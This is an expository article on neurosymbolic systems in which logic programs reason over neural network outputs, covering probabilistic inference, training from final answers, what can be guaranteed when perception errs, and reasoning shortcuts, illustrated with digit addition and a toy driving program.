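# Logic programs that reason over neural network outputs: what can be guaranteed when perception may be wrong

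## How a neural network supplies facts to a logic program

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a program written in formal logic. The network turns raw data, such as a camera image, a sound recording or a page of text, into statements about what the data show. The logic program then derives conclusions from those statements by fixed rules. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many parameters fitted to examples. It is good at recognising things in messy data, but nobody can tell from the parameters why it produced a particular output. A logic program cannot work from raw pixels, but when given statements it applies its rules exactly and produces a derivation that a person can check line by line.

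That exactness makes it possible to prove properties of the program, for instance that the conclusion "stop" follows from every set of facts that includes a pedestrian. The proof covers the step from facts to conclusion, but not the step from image to facts. The perception module (the network or networks that turn raw input into facts for the program) may miss the pedestrian, and the program then reasons correctly to a false conclusion. What can still be guaranteed about such a system depends first on how the network's output enters the program.

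### Facts, rules and queries

A logic program consists of facts and rules. A fact states that something is so: `red_light`, for example, states that there is a red light ahead. A rule has a head and a body, and the head follows whenever everything in the body holds. Three rules are enough for a small driving program:

```
must_stop if red_light
must_stop if pedestrian
may_go    if not must_stop
```

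The first two lines encode the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, a common example in the field that also appears in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025). The last line allows the car to drive if no reason to stop is found. Rules with the same head are alternatives, so either a red light or a pedestrian is enough to require a stop. In Prolog, a widely used logic programming language, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

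A user poses a query, such as `must_stop`, and the system determines whether it follows from the facts and rules. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013) describes two ways of doing this. Forward reasoning starts from the facts and applies rules until nothing new appears. From the single fact `pedestrian`, it adds `must_stop` and halts. Backward reasoning starts from the query. To prove `must_stop`, the system first tries to prove `red_light` and fails because no fact or rule supplies it. It then backtracks, tries `pedestrian`, and succeeds.

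### Negation as failure

The "not" in the last rule differs from the "not" of ordinary logic. The perception module lists only what is present, so it never states that there is no pedestrian. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes the inference rule for this situation, which is to conclude not-P if every possible proof of P fails. So `may_go` holds once the system has tried every way to prove `must_stop` and failed. This rule relies on the closed-world assumption that anything not stated or derivable is false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) contrasts this assumption with the open-world reading, under which a query's only answers are those that can be proved.

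*Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the effect of the closed-world assumption with a single rule, "a if b". In ordinary logic, the rule is consistent with three situations: neither a nor b is true, only a is true, or both are true. As a logic program, it allows only the first, because nothing makes b true and no other rule makes a true. All the rules for a head, taken together, therefore define it. In the driving program, `must_stop` is true if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The "only if" comes entirely from the closed-world assumption, since no rule states it.

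The program yields `may_go` when it is given no facts. If the car's camera lens is covered, the camera produces an empty list of objects, which under these rules means a clear road, so the program permits the car to go.

Rules with negation can also fail to determine which statements are true. For example, "a if not b" and "b if not a" don't determine whether a or b is true. ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language that Fierens and colleagues use, therefore requires the rules to make each statement either true or false for every choice of facts. The driving program meets this requirement because its "not" applies to a statement whose own rules contain no negation.

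### Hard and soft handoff

A typical image classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each possible label, and engineers read these numbers as probabilities. For one camera frame, the network might output 0.02 for `red_light` and 0.03 for `pedestrian`.

A hard handoff turns the most likely label into a fact and discards the probabilities. In this frame both statements are more likely false than true, so neither enters the program, and `may_go` follows without qualification. A soft handoff passes the probabilities along with the facts, and the program returns a probability for its conclusion, here 0.9506. The difference matters most when the network is unsure. If it had output 0.45 for each statement, the hard handoff would still have produced a plain `may_go`, while the soft handoff would have given `may_go` a probability of 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30.

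Researchers have also used vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text, as the perception module, with both kinds of handoff. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) uses a hard handoff. Its system prompts a model to read two handwritten numbers from an image and converts the reply, for instance "Answer: 640, 280", into bits. A circuit that encodes the rules of binary addition then returns 920. On the images with the most digits, a model with 7 billion parameters recognised the numbers with 52.06% accuracy, and the whole system had the same accuracy on the sums. When the same model had to give the sum directly, its accuracy was 1.85%. The circuit removed the arithmetic mistakes but did not correct the reading mistakes.

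Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, replace true-or-false querying, which they call the common approach, with a soft handoff. They prompt the model with a question such as "Is the cabinet currently open?" and extract the probabilities it assigns to "true", "false" and "null" as the next word. If "null" is the most likely, the fact gets probability 0.5. Otherwise, the fact's probability is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". They added "null" because training images usually contain the thing the question is about, which leaves little reason to trust the model's probabilities for objects out of view. The facts feed a robot's planner, but a logic program can use them in the same way. In the driving example, if a parked van hides the crossing and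 `pedestrian` gets 0.5, the probability of `may_go` falls to 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49, whereas a hard handoff would leave the hidden pedestrian off the list.

### From fact probabilities to a query probability

A soft handoff requires a way to define the probability of a conclusion when its premises are only probable. Most probabilistic logic languages use the distribution semantics, which De Raedt and Kimmig trace to work by Taisuke Sato in 1995. It treats each uncertain fact as the toss of a weighted coin. Each combination of outcomes gives one possible world, which contains the facts that came up true and everything that ordinary logic programming derives from them and the rules. The probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which it holds.

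In symbols, write $p(f)$ for the probability of an uncertain fact $f$, and $R$ for the rules. Let $S$ be the set of uncertain facts that come up true, so that all the others are false. This outcome has the weight

$$w(S) = \prod_{f \in S} p(f) \;\times\; \prod_{g \notin S} \bigl(1 - p(g)\bigr)$$

and a query $q$ has the probability

$$P(q) = \sum_{S \,:\; S \cup R \,\models\, q} w(S)$$

where $S \cup R \models q$ means that $q$ follows from the true facts together with the rules. Multiplying the probabilities presupposes that the facts are independent of one another, given the input.

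Two uncertain facts give the driving program four worlds:

| `red_light` | `pedestrian` | Weight | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 | `must_stop` |
| true | false | 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.0194 | `must_stop` |
| false | true | 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0294 | `must_stop` |
| false | false | 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506 | `may_go` |

So P(`may_go`) = 0.9506, and the other three weights add up to P(`must_stop`) = 0.0494. Adding 0.02 and 0.03 directly would give 0.05, because that sum counts the world with both a red light and a pedestrian twice.

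Every fact is either true or false within each world, and the closed-world assumption applies as before. If the program has no probabilistic fact for a hazard, such as a cyclist, that hazard is false in all four worlds, so the 0.0494 does not account for it.

Listing every world works for two facts but soon becomes impractical as facts are added, because $n$ uncertain facts produce $2^n$ worlds. A scene with forty uncertain facts has more than a trillion worlds.

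### Neural predicates and the steps of inference

In plain ProbLog the programmer writes the probabilities into the program by hand. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended the language so that a neural network can compute them. Their central device is the neural predicate, a predicate whose probability of being true is the output of a network. For a yes-or-no statement the programmer declares a neural fact:

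```
nn(m_red, [Image]) :: red_light(Image).
```

Here `m_red` names the network and `Image` is its input. If there are more than two possible values, the programmer lists them, and the network must assign them probabilities that sum to 1. The rest of ProbLog is unchanged. The logic program receives these probabilities but has no access to the network's parameters.

Their main test case, digit addition, has become a standard exercise for such systems. The input is two images of handwritten digits from a public collection called MNIST, and the answer is their sum. Two lines suffice, the first to declare the network with its ten possible outputs and the second to define the sum:

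```
nn(m_digit, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
sum(A, B, Total) if digit(A, M) and digit(B, N) and Total = M + N.
```

In a longer version of the paper, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) show how the system handles one query, whether the digits in an image of a 0 and an image of a 1 sum to 1. Inference begins with grounding, which replaces the variables A and B with the two images and keeps only what could help to prove the query. No digit above 1 can contribute to a sum of 1, so grounding discards eight of the ten possible values for each image. Two ground rules remain, one for the reading 0 + 1 and one for 1 + 0.

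Next, the images go through the network. In the paper's illustration, the network gives the image of the 0 a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. It gives the image of the 1 probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 for the same two digits. Neither pair adds up to 1 because the network also assigns some probability to the digits that grounding discarded.

The system then rewrites the ground program as a propositional formula over the uncertain facts that is true exactly when the query is true. For the sum, the formula is "(the first image is 0 and the second is 1) or (the first is 1 and the second is 0)". For the car, `may_go` becomes "not (`red_light` or `pedestrian`)". Negation as failure is now an ordinary "not", since the formula already includes the "only if" that the closed-world assumption supplied. The remaining task is a known computational problem called weighted model counting,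 which means multiplying the weights within each true/false assignment that satisfies the formula and adding up the products. The result is the query's probability under the distribution semantics.

A naive count is as slow as listing the worlds. Knowledge compilation avoids this by turning the formula into an equivalent one that can be counted in a single pass. In the compiled formula, the alternatives under an "or" can never both be true, and the parts of an "and" share no facts. For example, "`red_light` or `pedestrian`" breaks the condition on "or" because both facts can be true at once. It compiles to "`red_light`, or (not `red_light` and `pedestrian`)", an equivalent formula whose alternatives can't both be true.

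With the overlaps gone, every "or" can become an addition and every "and" a multiplication. Put $p$ at the leaf for each fact and $1-p$ at the leaf for its negation, and the formula is an arithmetic circuit, which the system evaluates from the leaves upward:

$$P(\texttt{must\_stop}) = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.03 = 0.0494$$
$$P(\texttt{may\_go}) = 0.98 \times 0.97 = 0.9506$$
$$P(\text{sum} = 1) = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

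The correct reading, 0 + 1, contributes 0.48 of the 0.50 query probability. The remaining 0.02 comes from the reading 1 + 0, which gets both digits wrong but still gives the right sum. Part of a query's probability can therefore come from worlds that misdescribe the input.

Most of the computing time goes into grounding and compilation. Manhaeve and colleagues report that these steps take 0.01 seconds on average in digit addition, compared with 0.002 seconds for running the network and evaluating the circuit. In their largest program, a simplified poker game, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. But a circuit's structure depends on the rules and the query, and new images change only the numbers at its leaves. Digit addition therefore needs just 19 circuits, one for each sum from 0 to 18. A car's manufacturer could compile `may_go` once, and the car could then re-evaluate the same small expression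 for every frame.

### Training from final answers

Training a perception module usually requires someone to label each light and each pedestrian in thousands of images. With the circuit, the module can be trained without these labels. In digit addition, the training data consist of pairs of images labelled only with their sum, not with the individual digits. Rader and Russo (2026) point out in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* that a sum of 4 leaves five possibilities: 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 2 + 2, 3 + 1 and 4 + 0.

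Training raises the query probability of the known answer. The usual loss, the quantity that training makes small, is $\mathcal{L} = -\log P(q)$, averaged over the examples. An arithmetic circuit contains only sums and products, so the system can differentiate it, and the chain rule carries the correction through to the network's parameters. For a single example this gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{P(q)} \sum_i c_i \, \nabla p_i$$

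Here $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the $i$-th fact, $c_i$ is the derivative of $P(q)$ with respect to $p_i$, and $\nabla$ denotes the derivatives with respect to all the network's parameters. The circuit yields $c_i$, and backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, yields $\nabla p_i$. In the example above, the derivative of P(sum = 1) is 0.6 with respect to "the first image is a 0" and 0.2 with respect to "the first image is a 1". Both readings could explain the sum, but training gives three times as much weight to raising the probability of 0, because the network already favours a 1 for the other image. Over thousands of pairs, in which each digit appears in many different sums, these small preferences usually combine to produce a consistent classifier.

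Manhaeve and colleagues compared this with an ordinary network that sorts pairs of images directly into the 19 sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.20% of the test sums right and the ordinary network got 93.46%. With 3,000 pairs, the figures were 92.18% and 78.32%. With 300, they were 67.19% and 23.64%, although DeepProbLog's result varied by about 25 points between runs. DeepProbLog does better because its neural predicate has to learn only ten digits, while the ordinary network has to learn a hundred combinations of them. The trained digit classifier also worked for adding two-digit numbers, with 93.36% accuracy and no further training.

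All these figures count correct sums. A network trained only on answers can get them right while attaching the wrong meanings to its symbols.

### Other languages with the same design

Several other systems take the same approach but implement it differently. *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2020) attaches network outputs to answer set programs, a kind of logic program that may have several solutions, and uses a solver where DeepProbLog builds circuits. It also shows that rules can correct a network's errors. A network trained on only 15 images of Sudoku boards read 15% of the test boards without a mistake, and this rose to 71% when the program ruled out readings that admit no valid solution. The driving program cannot correct errors this way because its rules allow every combination of lights and pedestrians.

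Neurosymbolic systems are similar enough to share software. *DeepLog* (2026) is a framework built on the observation that these systems all enumerate symbolic structures, attach neural scores to them and aggregate the results. It evaluates its circuits on graphics processors.

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) builds on Datalog, a logic language for relational data. To run faster, it keeps only the *k* most likely proofs of each conclusion, so its probabilities may not be exact. The default, *k* = 1, works well for training, but the output is then the probability of the most likely proof rather than of the conclusion. In the example frame, the one proof kept for `must_stop` uses only the pedestrian and gives 0.03, while the exact probability is 0.0494.

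## Stating the guarantee and what it depends on

To turn a proof about a logic program into a guarantee about the road ahead, we must assume that the facts are true, the rules are deductively sound and the software's inference is exact. If all three assumptions hold, the program's conclusion is true.

The American missile warning system of 1960 mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack. Smith (1985) asked in *The Limits of Correctness* what it would have meant to prove that system correct, and Ladkin (1996) also discusses the case in *Limiting Program Verification*. Suppose someone had proved that the program raised the alarm exactly when the radar signals met its criteria for an attack. The alarm could still have been false, because an echo from the moon could meet those criteria.

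For a hard handoff, the whole argument fits on one line. Write $s(x)$ for the facts that the perception module supplies for an input $x$, and $\alpha(x)$ for the true facts. Let $r$ be the function from facts to conclusions that the rules define, $\hat r$ the function that the software actually computes, and $o(x)$ the true answer. Then

$$\hat r(s(x)) = r(s(x)) = r(\alpha(x)) = o(x)$$

The equalities hold, from left to right, because the inference is exact, the facts are true and the rules are sound. With a soft handoff, the program returns a probability, so a guarantee must be about how often such conclusions are true.

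### True facts

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, call the condition on the facts symbol correctness. In their notation, a network $f_\theta$ outputs numbers and a function $g$ converts them into symbols, here a list of facts. The model is symbol correct on $x$ if and only if

$$g(f_\theta(x)) = \alpha(x)$$

A system is output correct on $x$ if its final answer matches $o(x)$. If the rules are correct, symbol correctness implies output correctness. The converse can fail because different facts can lead to the same answer, as 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 do.

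The definition requires the two lists to be equal, so omitting a true fact is as much an error as including a false one. This matters for the driving program because negation as failure treats an unreported pedestrian as absent. The definition also assumes that $\alpha(x)$ exists, but a picture of a cat, for example, has no true pair of digits. In the driving case, someone has to decide whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian before anyone can count errors.

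People have to check this condition by labeling the scenes. Nobody has a formal definition of how a pedestrian looks in pixels, so the evidence is statistical. If 299 randomly chosen frames contain no error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate on such frames is below 1%, because $0.99^{299} < 0.05$. The same confidence in a rate below one in a million requires about three million error-free frames.

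An engineer can also write the assumption down and prove what follows from it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does this with perception contracts. For each state of the vehicle, a contract gives a set that contains every output the perception module can produce within a stated range of environments. Researchers have built contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and used them to prove that the car stays in its lane, so the reliability of these proofs depends on the quality of that data.

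Automatic checks on the facts catch some errors, but they mostly test form. In *CPUNeSy* (2026), a language model extracts facts from text, and software checks whether each fact has the right type and is supported by the source. In medical calculations, a value can have the right type and unit but still be the wrong number. For contracts, a second language model rechecks the facts, but it may misread the text in the same way as the first.

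### Why training on answers is not enough

Training on final answers cannot in general guarantee symbol correctness. Bembenek and Murray show this with a program that takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ. A network that reads every handwritten 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. The swapped reading fits the answers as well as the intended one, so no network design, training method or quantity of answers can rule it out.

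The driving program has the same weakness. If a network outputs `red_light` for pedestrians and `pedestrian` for red lights, `must_stop` is still correct in every frame, because either fact is enough to derive it.

The result applies only to some programs. In digit addition, a sum of 0 can only come from two 0s, which gives training a known starting point. The result also assumes that the network gets no other information about the symbols, so it does not cover a network already trained on labelled digits.

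Bembenek and Murray also measured how often the problem arises in digit addition. Using Scallop, they trained 100 networks from different random starting points on 30,000 pairs of images each. In 94 runs, the networks got on average 98% of both the sums and the digit pairs right. In the other six, they got about 48% of the sums right but essentially none of the pairs. These six networks had learned to read some digits as one too high and others as one too low, and the errors cancelled in about half the pairs.

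### Sound rules

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as deductively sound if it ranks the true answer highest when given the true facts, for every combination of the two that can occur in the data. In the notation above, $r(\alpha(x)) = o(x)$ for every input that can occur. This holds when the rules are correct and complete and the inference preserves correctness and completeness, which the paper states DeepProbLog's inference does. Digit addition therefore qualifies, while systems with incomplete, mistaken or learned rules may not.

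The driving program is not sound, even when perception makes no errors. Suppose a cyclist crosses in front of the car, with no pedestrian or red light in view. The perception module correctly supplies an empty list, since it can report only pedestrians and red lights, and the program concludes `may_go`. Rewriting the rules over the same two facts cannot fix this, because an empty road produces the same list and the car should be allowed to go there. The designer has to add a fact for cyclists. Soundness therefore depends on which facts the program can express as well as on its rules.

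People who know traffic law and driving can check this condition without running the network. Two facts allow only four combinations, so a reviewer can check them all, but that would not reveal the cyclist. To find such gaps, the reviewer has to write down the true facts of recorded scenes by hand and compare the program's answer with what a competent driver should do.

### Exact inference

This is the only one of the three conditions that a computer can check. Usually, the complicated program outputs a certificate along with its answer, and a much simpler program checks the certificate.

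In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) did this for the step that turns a formula into a circuit. Their checker confirms that the circuit is equivalent to the original formula, and a second program computes the weighted count from the circuit. They proved both programs correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The tools handled all but the largest circuits that a leading compiler produced for formulas from a 2022 competition.

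They also found that an earlier certification method could accept a wrong compilation. For the formula "$x_1$ or $x_3$" over three variables, a faulty compiler could return a formula with four satisfying assignments instead of six and still pass the checks. If every variable had probability 0.5, the computed query probability would be 0.5 instead of 0.75.

NeurASP uses answer set programs, which depend on solvers that also have bugs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that clasp, a widely used solver, in its default configuration found no solution to a program that has two. Its maintainers fixed the bug within days of Philipp's report. AI agents under his direction built two verified checkers for such solvers, and both accepted 15,662 of the 15,693 answers they examined. The certificates cover only the grounded program, so users still have to trust the grounding step. *Towards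 a Certifying Grounder* (2026) describes work on certifying that step too.

If a system gives up exactness for speed, as Scallop does by default, a guarantee has to allow for the resulting error.

Even a perfect check of the inference does not check the facts. For example, *A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean* (2026) translates facts and rules into axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and queries into theorems. If `pedestrian` is an axiom, Lean will accept a proof of `must_stop` even when the road is empty.

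### The basic risk inequality

In practice the conditions hold most of the time, and what matters is how often they fail. Let $A$ be the event that at least one relevant fact is wrong, where a fact is relevant if it can affect the conclusion. Let $B$ be the event that the rules give the wrong answer from the true facts. If the inference is exact and neither event occurs, the chain of equalities holds and the conclusion is true. A wrong conclusion therefore requires $A$ or $B$, so

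$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le P(A \cup B) \le P(A) + P(B)$$

The inequality does not require the two kinds of error to be independent. If the inference is not certified, the right-hand side needs a third term, the probability of an inference error. $P(A)$ is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual facts. Suppose `red_light` is wrong in 0.5% of frames, `pedestrian` is wrong in 1%, and the rules err in 0.2% because they omit some hazards. Then the car's conclusion is wrong in at most 1.7% of frames.

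The actual error rate may be much lower, because some perception errors don't change the program's answer. A car that misses a pedestrian at a red light still stops for the light. In Bembenek and Murray's six bad runs, nearly every pair contained a misread digit, so the inequality allowed an error rate close to 100%, while the actual rate was about 52%.

A network can also have a low overall error rate but a high one in dangerous situations. If pedestrians appear in 1% of frames, a network that never detects any has an error rate of 1% on `pedestrian`, and the car in the example could still meet its 1.7% bound. Applying the inequality separately to the frames that contain pedestrians reveals the problem, because $P(A)$ is then 100% for this network. The inequality holds for any subset of frames, provided that all the probabilities refer to that subset.

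### Rule compliance, stability and truth

People make three different claims about these systems, and evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for another. Rule compliance means the output satisfies the rules, given the perceived facts. Stability means small changes to the input do not change the output. Truth means the output is correct about the world.

In the example frame, the network gives 0.02 to `red_light` and 0.03 to `pedestrian`. Suppose the frame shows a person in dark clothing on an unlit crossing at night. With a hard handoff, neither fact enters the program, so it concludes `may_go`, which complies with the rules even though a person is on the crossing.

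Now suppose an engineer proves, as is possible for some networks, that neither probability can exceed 0.10 if every pixel changes in brightness by at most 1%. The hard handoff then gives `may_go` for every image in that range, and the soft handoff gives it a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The conclusion is stable but false, because there is a person on the crossing. The engineer has proved that the network misses this person in every one of those images.

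It can be easy for a network to satisfy a rule while misreading its inputs. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reads three images of digits and is trained only to make the first two readings add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule every time by reading every image as 0.

### Stating the assumptions

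Position papers from 2026 identify different weak points in these guarantees. For Marra and colleagues, the weak point is shared meaning, which they call semantic alignment. A guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the formal specification captures that requirement and the model's computations respect the specified meaning of the symbols. The same applies to a shield, which blocks actions that violate a specification, because its guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. Where full certification is infeasible, Marra and colleagues suggest probability bounds, certificates for single components, or guarantees limited to stated operating conditions.

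*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the translation from scene to symbols. If a pedestrian is missing from the scene graph, a structured list of objects and their relations, the later reasoning can be formally correct but not match the real scene. The paper proposes a contract for each component that states what it assumes and what its outputs should satisfy. The assumptions might cover sensor quality, weather and response time. If they fail, the component should report "unknown". For example, a camera with a covered lens should report "unknown" rather than pass the driving program an empty list, which would imply that the road is clear.

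*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes systems along four dimensions: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The assurance scale runs from networks trained without any requirements to networks whose architecture enforces them. Systems in between use requirements as constraints during training or give zero probability to outputs that would violate them. Chiatti and colleagues add that assurances built on physical laws can weaken when the assumed structure is wrong. A high place on this scale is mainly evidence of rule compliance. A driving system that can never output `may_go` together with `pedestrian` would rank well, but it could still miss the person at the night crossing.

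These papers argue from examples and do not measure how often each assumption fails. Their proposals are most useful as a list of what a guarantee should state. For the driving program, a usable guarantee would specify the roads and weather it covers, the error rate of each fact under those conditions, the hazards the rules include, and the software that checked the inference.

### What the symbolic part contributes

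A conditional guarantee is weaker than an unconditional one, but an ordinary network that maps images directly to "stop" or "go" offers neither. When such a network wrongly outputs "go" at a crossing, engineers see only that output, whereas a logic program leaves a record of the facts it was given and what it derived from them. If the car stops on an empty road, the derivation contains the false fact. If it fails to stop, the list of facts shows whether the pedestrian was missing or the rules did not cover the hazard.

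Marra and colleagues note that a user can also correct a wrong symbol and see how the conclusion changes. They caution that the record explains the reasoning over the symbols but not why the network produced them. The record can also be misleading. If the network reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, the explanation is "4 + 4 = 8", which gives the correct answer but doesn't match the images.

Proofs about the rules also stay valid when someone retrains or replaces the network. Bembenek and Murray use the example that the sum of two non-negative digits is at least as large as either digit, which can be proved without images. The claim holds for the handwritten digits themselves if the network is symbol correct on the input, and otherwise only for the digits as perceived. The same network also works with different rules, so replacing addition with subtraction gives a system that subtracts handwritten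 digits without further training. Its answers are correct whenever the network reads the digits correctly. Zheng and colleagues extend the idea to whole vehicles. If an updated component still meets its contract and the obligations at its interfaces, engineers need not verify the entire system again.

Finally, different people can test the conditions separately, using labelled images for the facts, traffic experts' judgment for the rules, and a certificate checker for the inference. Most of the work is in labelling the images. Training on final answers avoids labelling every light and pedestrian, but measuring how often the facts are wrong still requires some of those labels.

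## Checking that the learned symbols mean what the rules assume

Training on final answers rewards correct conclusions but doesn't check the network's facts against the scene. The network can therefore learn a reasoning shortcut, an assignment of meanings to symbols that gives correct answers through wrong facts. Accuracy on new examples doesn't reveal the problem, because those answers are also correct. The problem appears when someone uses the same facts with a different rule.

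### Right answers from wrong facts

A network that reads every handwritten 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every XOR right (1 if the two bits differ, 0 if they are equal). Suppose an engineer keeps the network but replaces XOR with AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1.

| True bits | Bits as read | True XOR | Computed XOR | True AND | Computed AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
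| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The AND is right in only two of the four rows, so the new program fails on half of its inputs if the four pairs are equally common. No test of the XOR program could have revealed this problem.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a driving version. A network that reads pedestrians as red lights makes an ordinary car stop whenever it should. Now put the same network in an ambulance, which may cross on red during an emergency:

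```
must_stop if pedestrian
must_stop if red_light and not emergency
may_go    if not must_stop
```

When a person is on the crossing during an emergency, the network outputs `red_light` but not `pedestrian`, and the program infers `may_go`. The new rules and the inference are both correct.

Formal verification has the same problem. An engineer who wants to prove that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians may have to define "pedestrian" by the network's output. If the network has learned the wrong meaning for that symbol, the proof does not show that the vehicle stops for real pedestrians.

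A shortcut does no harm if the rules and driving conditions stay the same and nobody relies on the individual facts. The answers are then as accurate and as compliant with the rules as those of a network that perceives the scene correctly. But the guarantee has to rest on the measured accuracy of the answers under those conditions, because the facts may be false and sound rules guarantee correct answers only when the facts are true.

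### What counts as a shortcut

Write $g$ for the list of true facts, $r$ for the function from facts to conclusions that the rules define, and $m(g)$ for the facts that the network reports when the truth is $g$. In the definition that *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* sets out, $m$ is a reasoning shortcut if it meets three conditions:

- $m(g) \neq g$ for at least one list $g$;
- some network that the training could produce behaves as $m$ describes;
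- $r(m(g)) = r(g)$ for every $g$ that occurs in the training data.

In general, $m(g)$ is the network's average output on inputs whose true facts are $g$, which is a probability distribution over lists. The definition also covers a network that reads every training scene correctly but misreads a combination missing from the training data, such as a pedestrian in front of a red light.

If $m(g)$ is always a single list, we can count the shortcuts. When $M$ lists lead to the same conclusion, the network can map each of them to any of the $M$ without changing the conclusion, which gives $M^M$ possibilities. The total is the product of these counts over all conclusions. For XOR, two lists lead to each answer, so $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ mappings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In the original driving program, one list leads to `may_go` and three lead to `must_stop`, so $1^1 \times 3^3 = 27$ mappings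 fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

These counts assume that the network can learn any mapping and that every combination of facts occurs in training. Missing combinations allow more shortcuts. Limits on the network remove some; for example, if it has to read each bit from its own image, the only XOR shortcut left is to flip both bits.

The driving program would have no shortcuts if one detector received only the parts of the image showing traffic lights and another only the parts showing people. When the only hazard is a red light, the pedestrian detector receives the same input as on an empty road, where it has to report nothing. The light detector must then report the red light, or the car would go. The same argument applies when the only hazard is a pedestrian. But this design needs software that first finds the lights and people in the image, and that software also makes errors.

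### Label risk and concept risk

Two quantities make the gap between answers and facts precise. The label risk measures how badly the system predicts the answers, and the concept risk measures how badly the network predicts the facts:

$$\mathcal{R}_Y = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log P(y \mid x)], \qquad \mathcal{R}_C = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(g \mid x)]$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the query probability of the correct answer $y$, and $p(g \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the complete list of true facts. Training on answers lowers $\mathcal{R}_Y$. Ideally, a low $\mathcal{R}_Y$ would imply a low $\mathcal{R}_C$.

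*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* presents a theorem showing that a network can often give the right answers even though its symbols don't mean what the rules assume. The theorem uses a measure called knowledge complexity, which is the number of lists of facts incompatible with an answer, averaged over the answers in the data. This measure can be at most one less than the total number of lists, and it reaches that value only if each answer fits exactly one list. If it is lower, and the network can represent any function, then some network has zero risk on the answers (label risk) but infinite risk on the facts (concept risk).

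Of the driving program's four lists, the answer `may_go` excludes three and `must_stop` excludes one. If a tenth of the frames require a stop, the knowledge complexity is $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$, which is below the maximum of 3, so the theorem applies. The network that swaps pedestrians and red lights is an example, because it gives the true list a probability of 0 whenever exactly one hazard is present, and $-\log 0$ is infinite.

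The theorem proves that such a network exists, not that training will find it. How often training finds one is an empirical question, but researchers have seen standard training produce shortcuts on many of the field's benchmarks.

### When correct answers do imply correct facts

Shortcuts are not inevitable. If a task has no shortcuts of the kind that can be counted, then under mild assumptions a network that fits the answers perfectly on unlimited data also identifies the facts correctly. The main assumption is that splitting probability between two lists of facts with different conclusions always lowers the probability of the top conclusion. DeepProbLog and some systems based on fuzzy logic satisfy this assumption.

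*On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2024) gives an explicit bound for imperfect networks. It applies when one classifier reads $M$ separate items, such as two digit images, and the rules combine the results. The rules are M-unambiguous if $M$ copies of one symbol never give the same answer as $M$ copies of another. Digit addition is M-unambiguous because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all give different sums, but XOR is not, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

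For two items drawn independently and $c$ possible symbols, M-unambiguity implies

$$R \le \sqrt{c(c-1)\,R_P}$$

where $R$ is the share of items that the classifier misreads and $R_P$ is the share of wrong answers. The bound goes to zero with $R_P$, but slowly. With ten digits it is $\sqrt{90 R_P}$, which exceeds 1 as soon as more than about 1.1% of the sums are wrong. DeepProbLog got 2.8% of its test sums wrong in the experiment by Manhaeve and colleagues, so the bound gives no information about its digits.

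The bound guarantees that at most 1% of digits are misread only if the error rate on sums is no more than about one in 900,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 2.7 million sums without an error, whereas 299 labeled digits, all read correctly, are enough to confirm the 1% limit directly with the same confidence. The bound explains why training on sums can work, but labels are a much more practical way to establish an error rate.

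Bembenek and Murray's six failed digit-addition runs show that M-unambiguity does not ensure that training succeeds either. The networks also got many sums wrong, so these failures were not shortcuts in the formal sense and could be detected from the sums alone.

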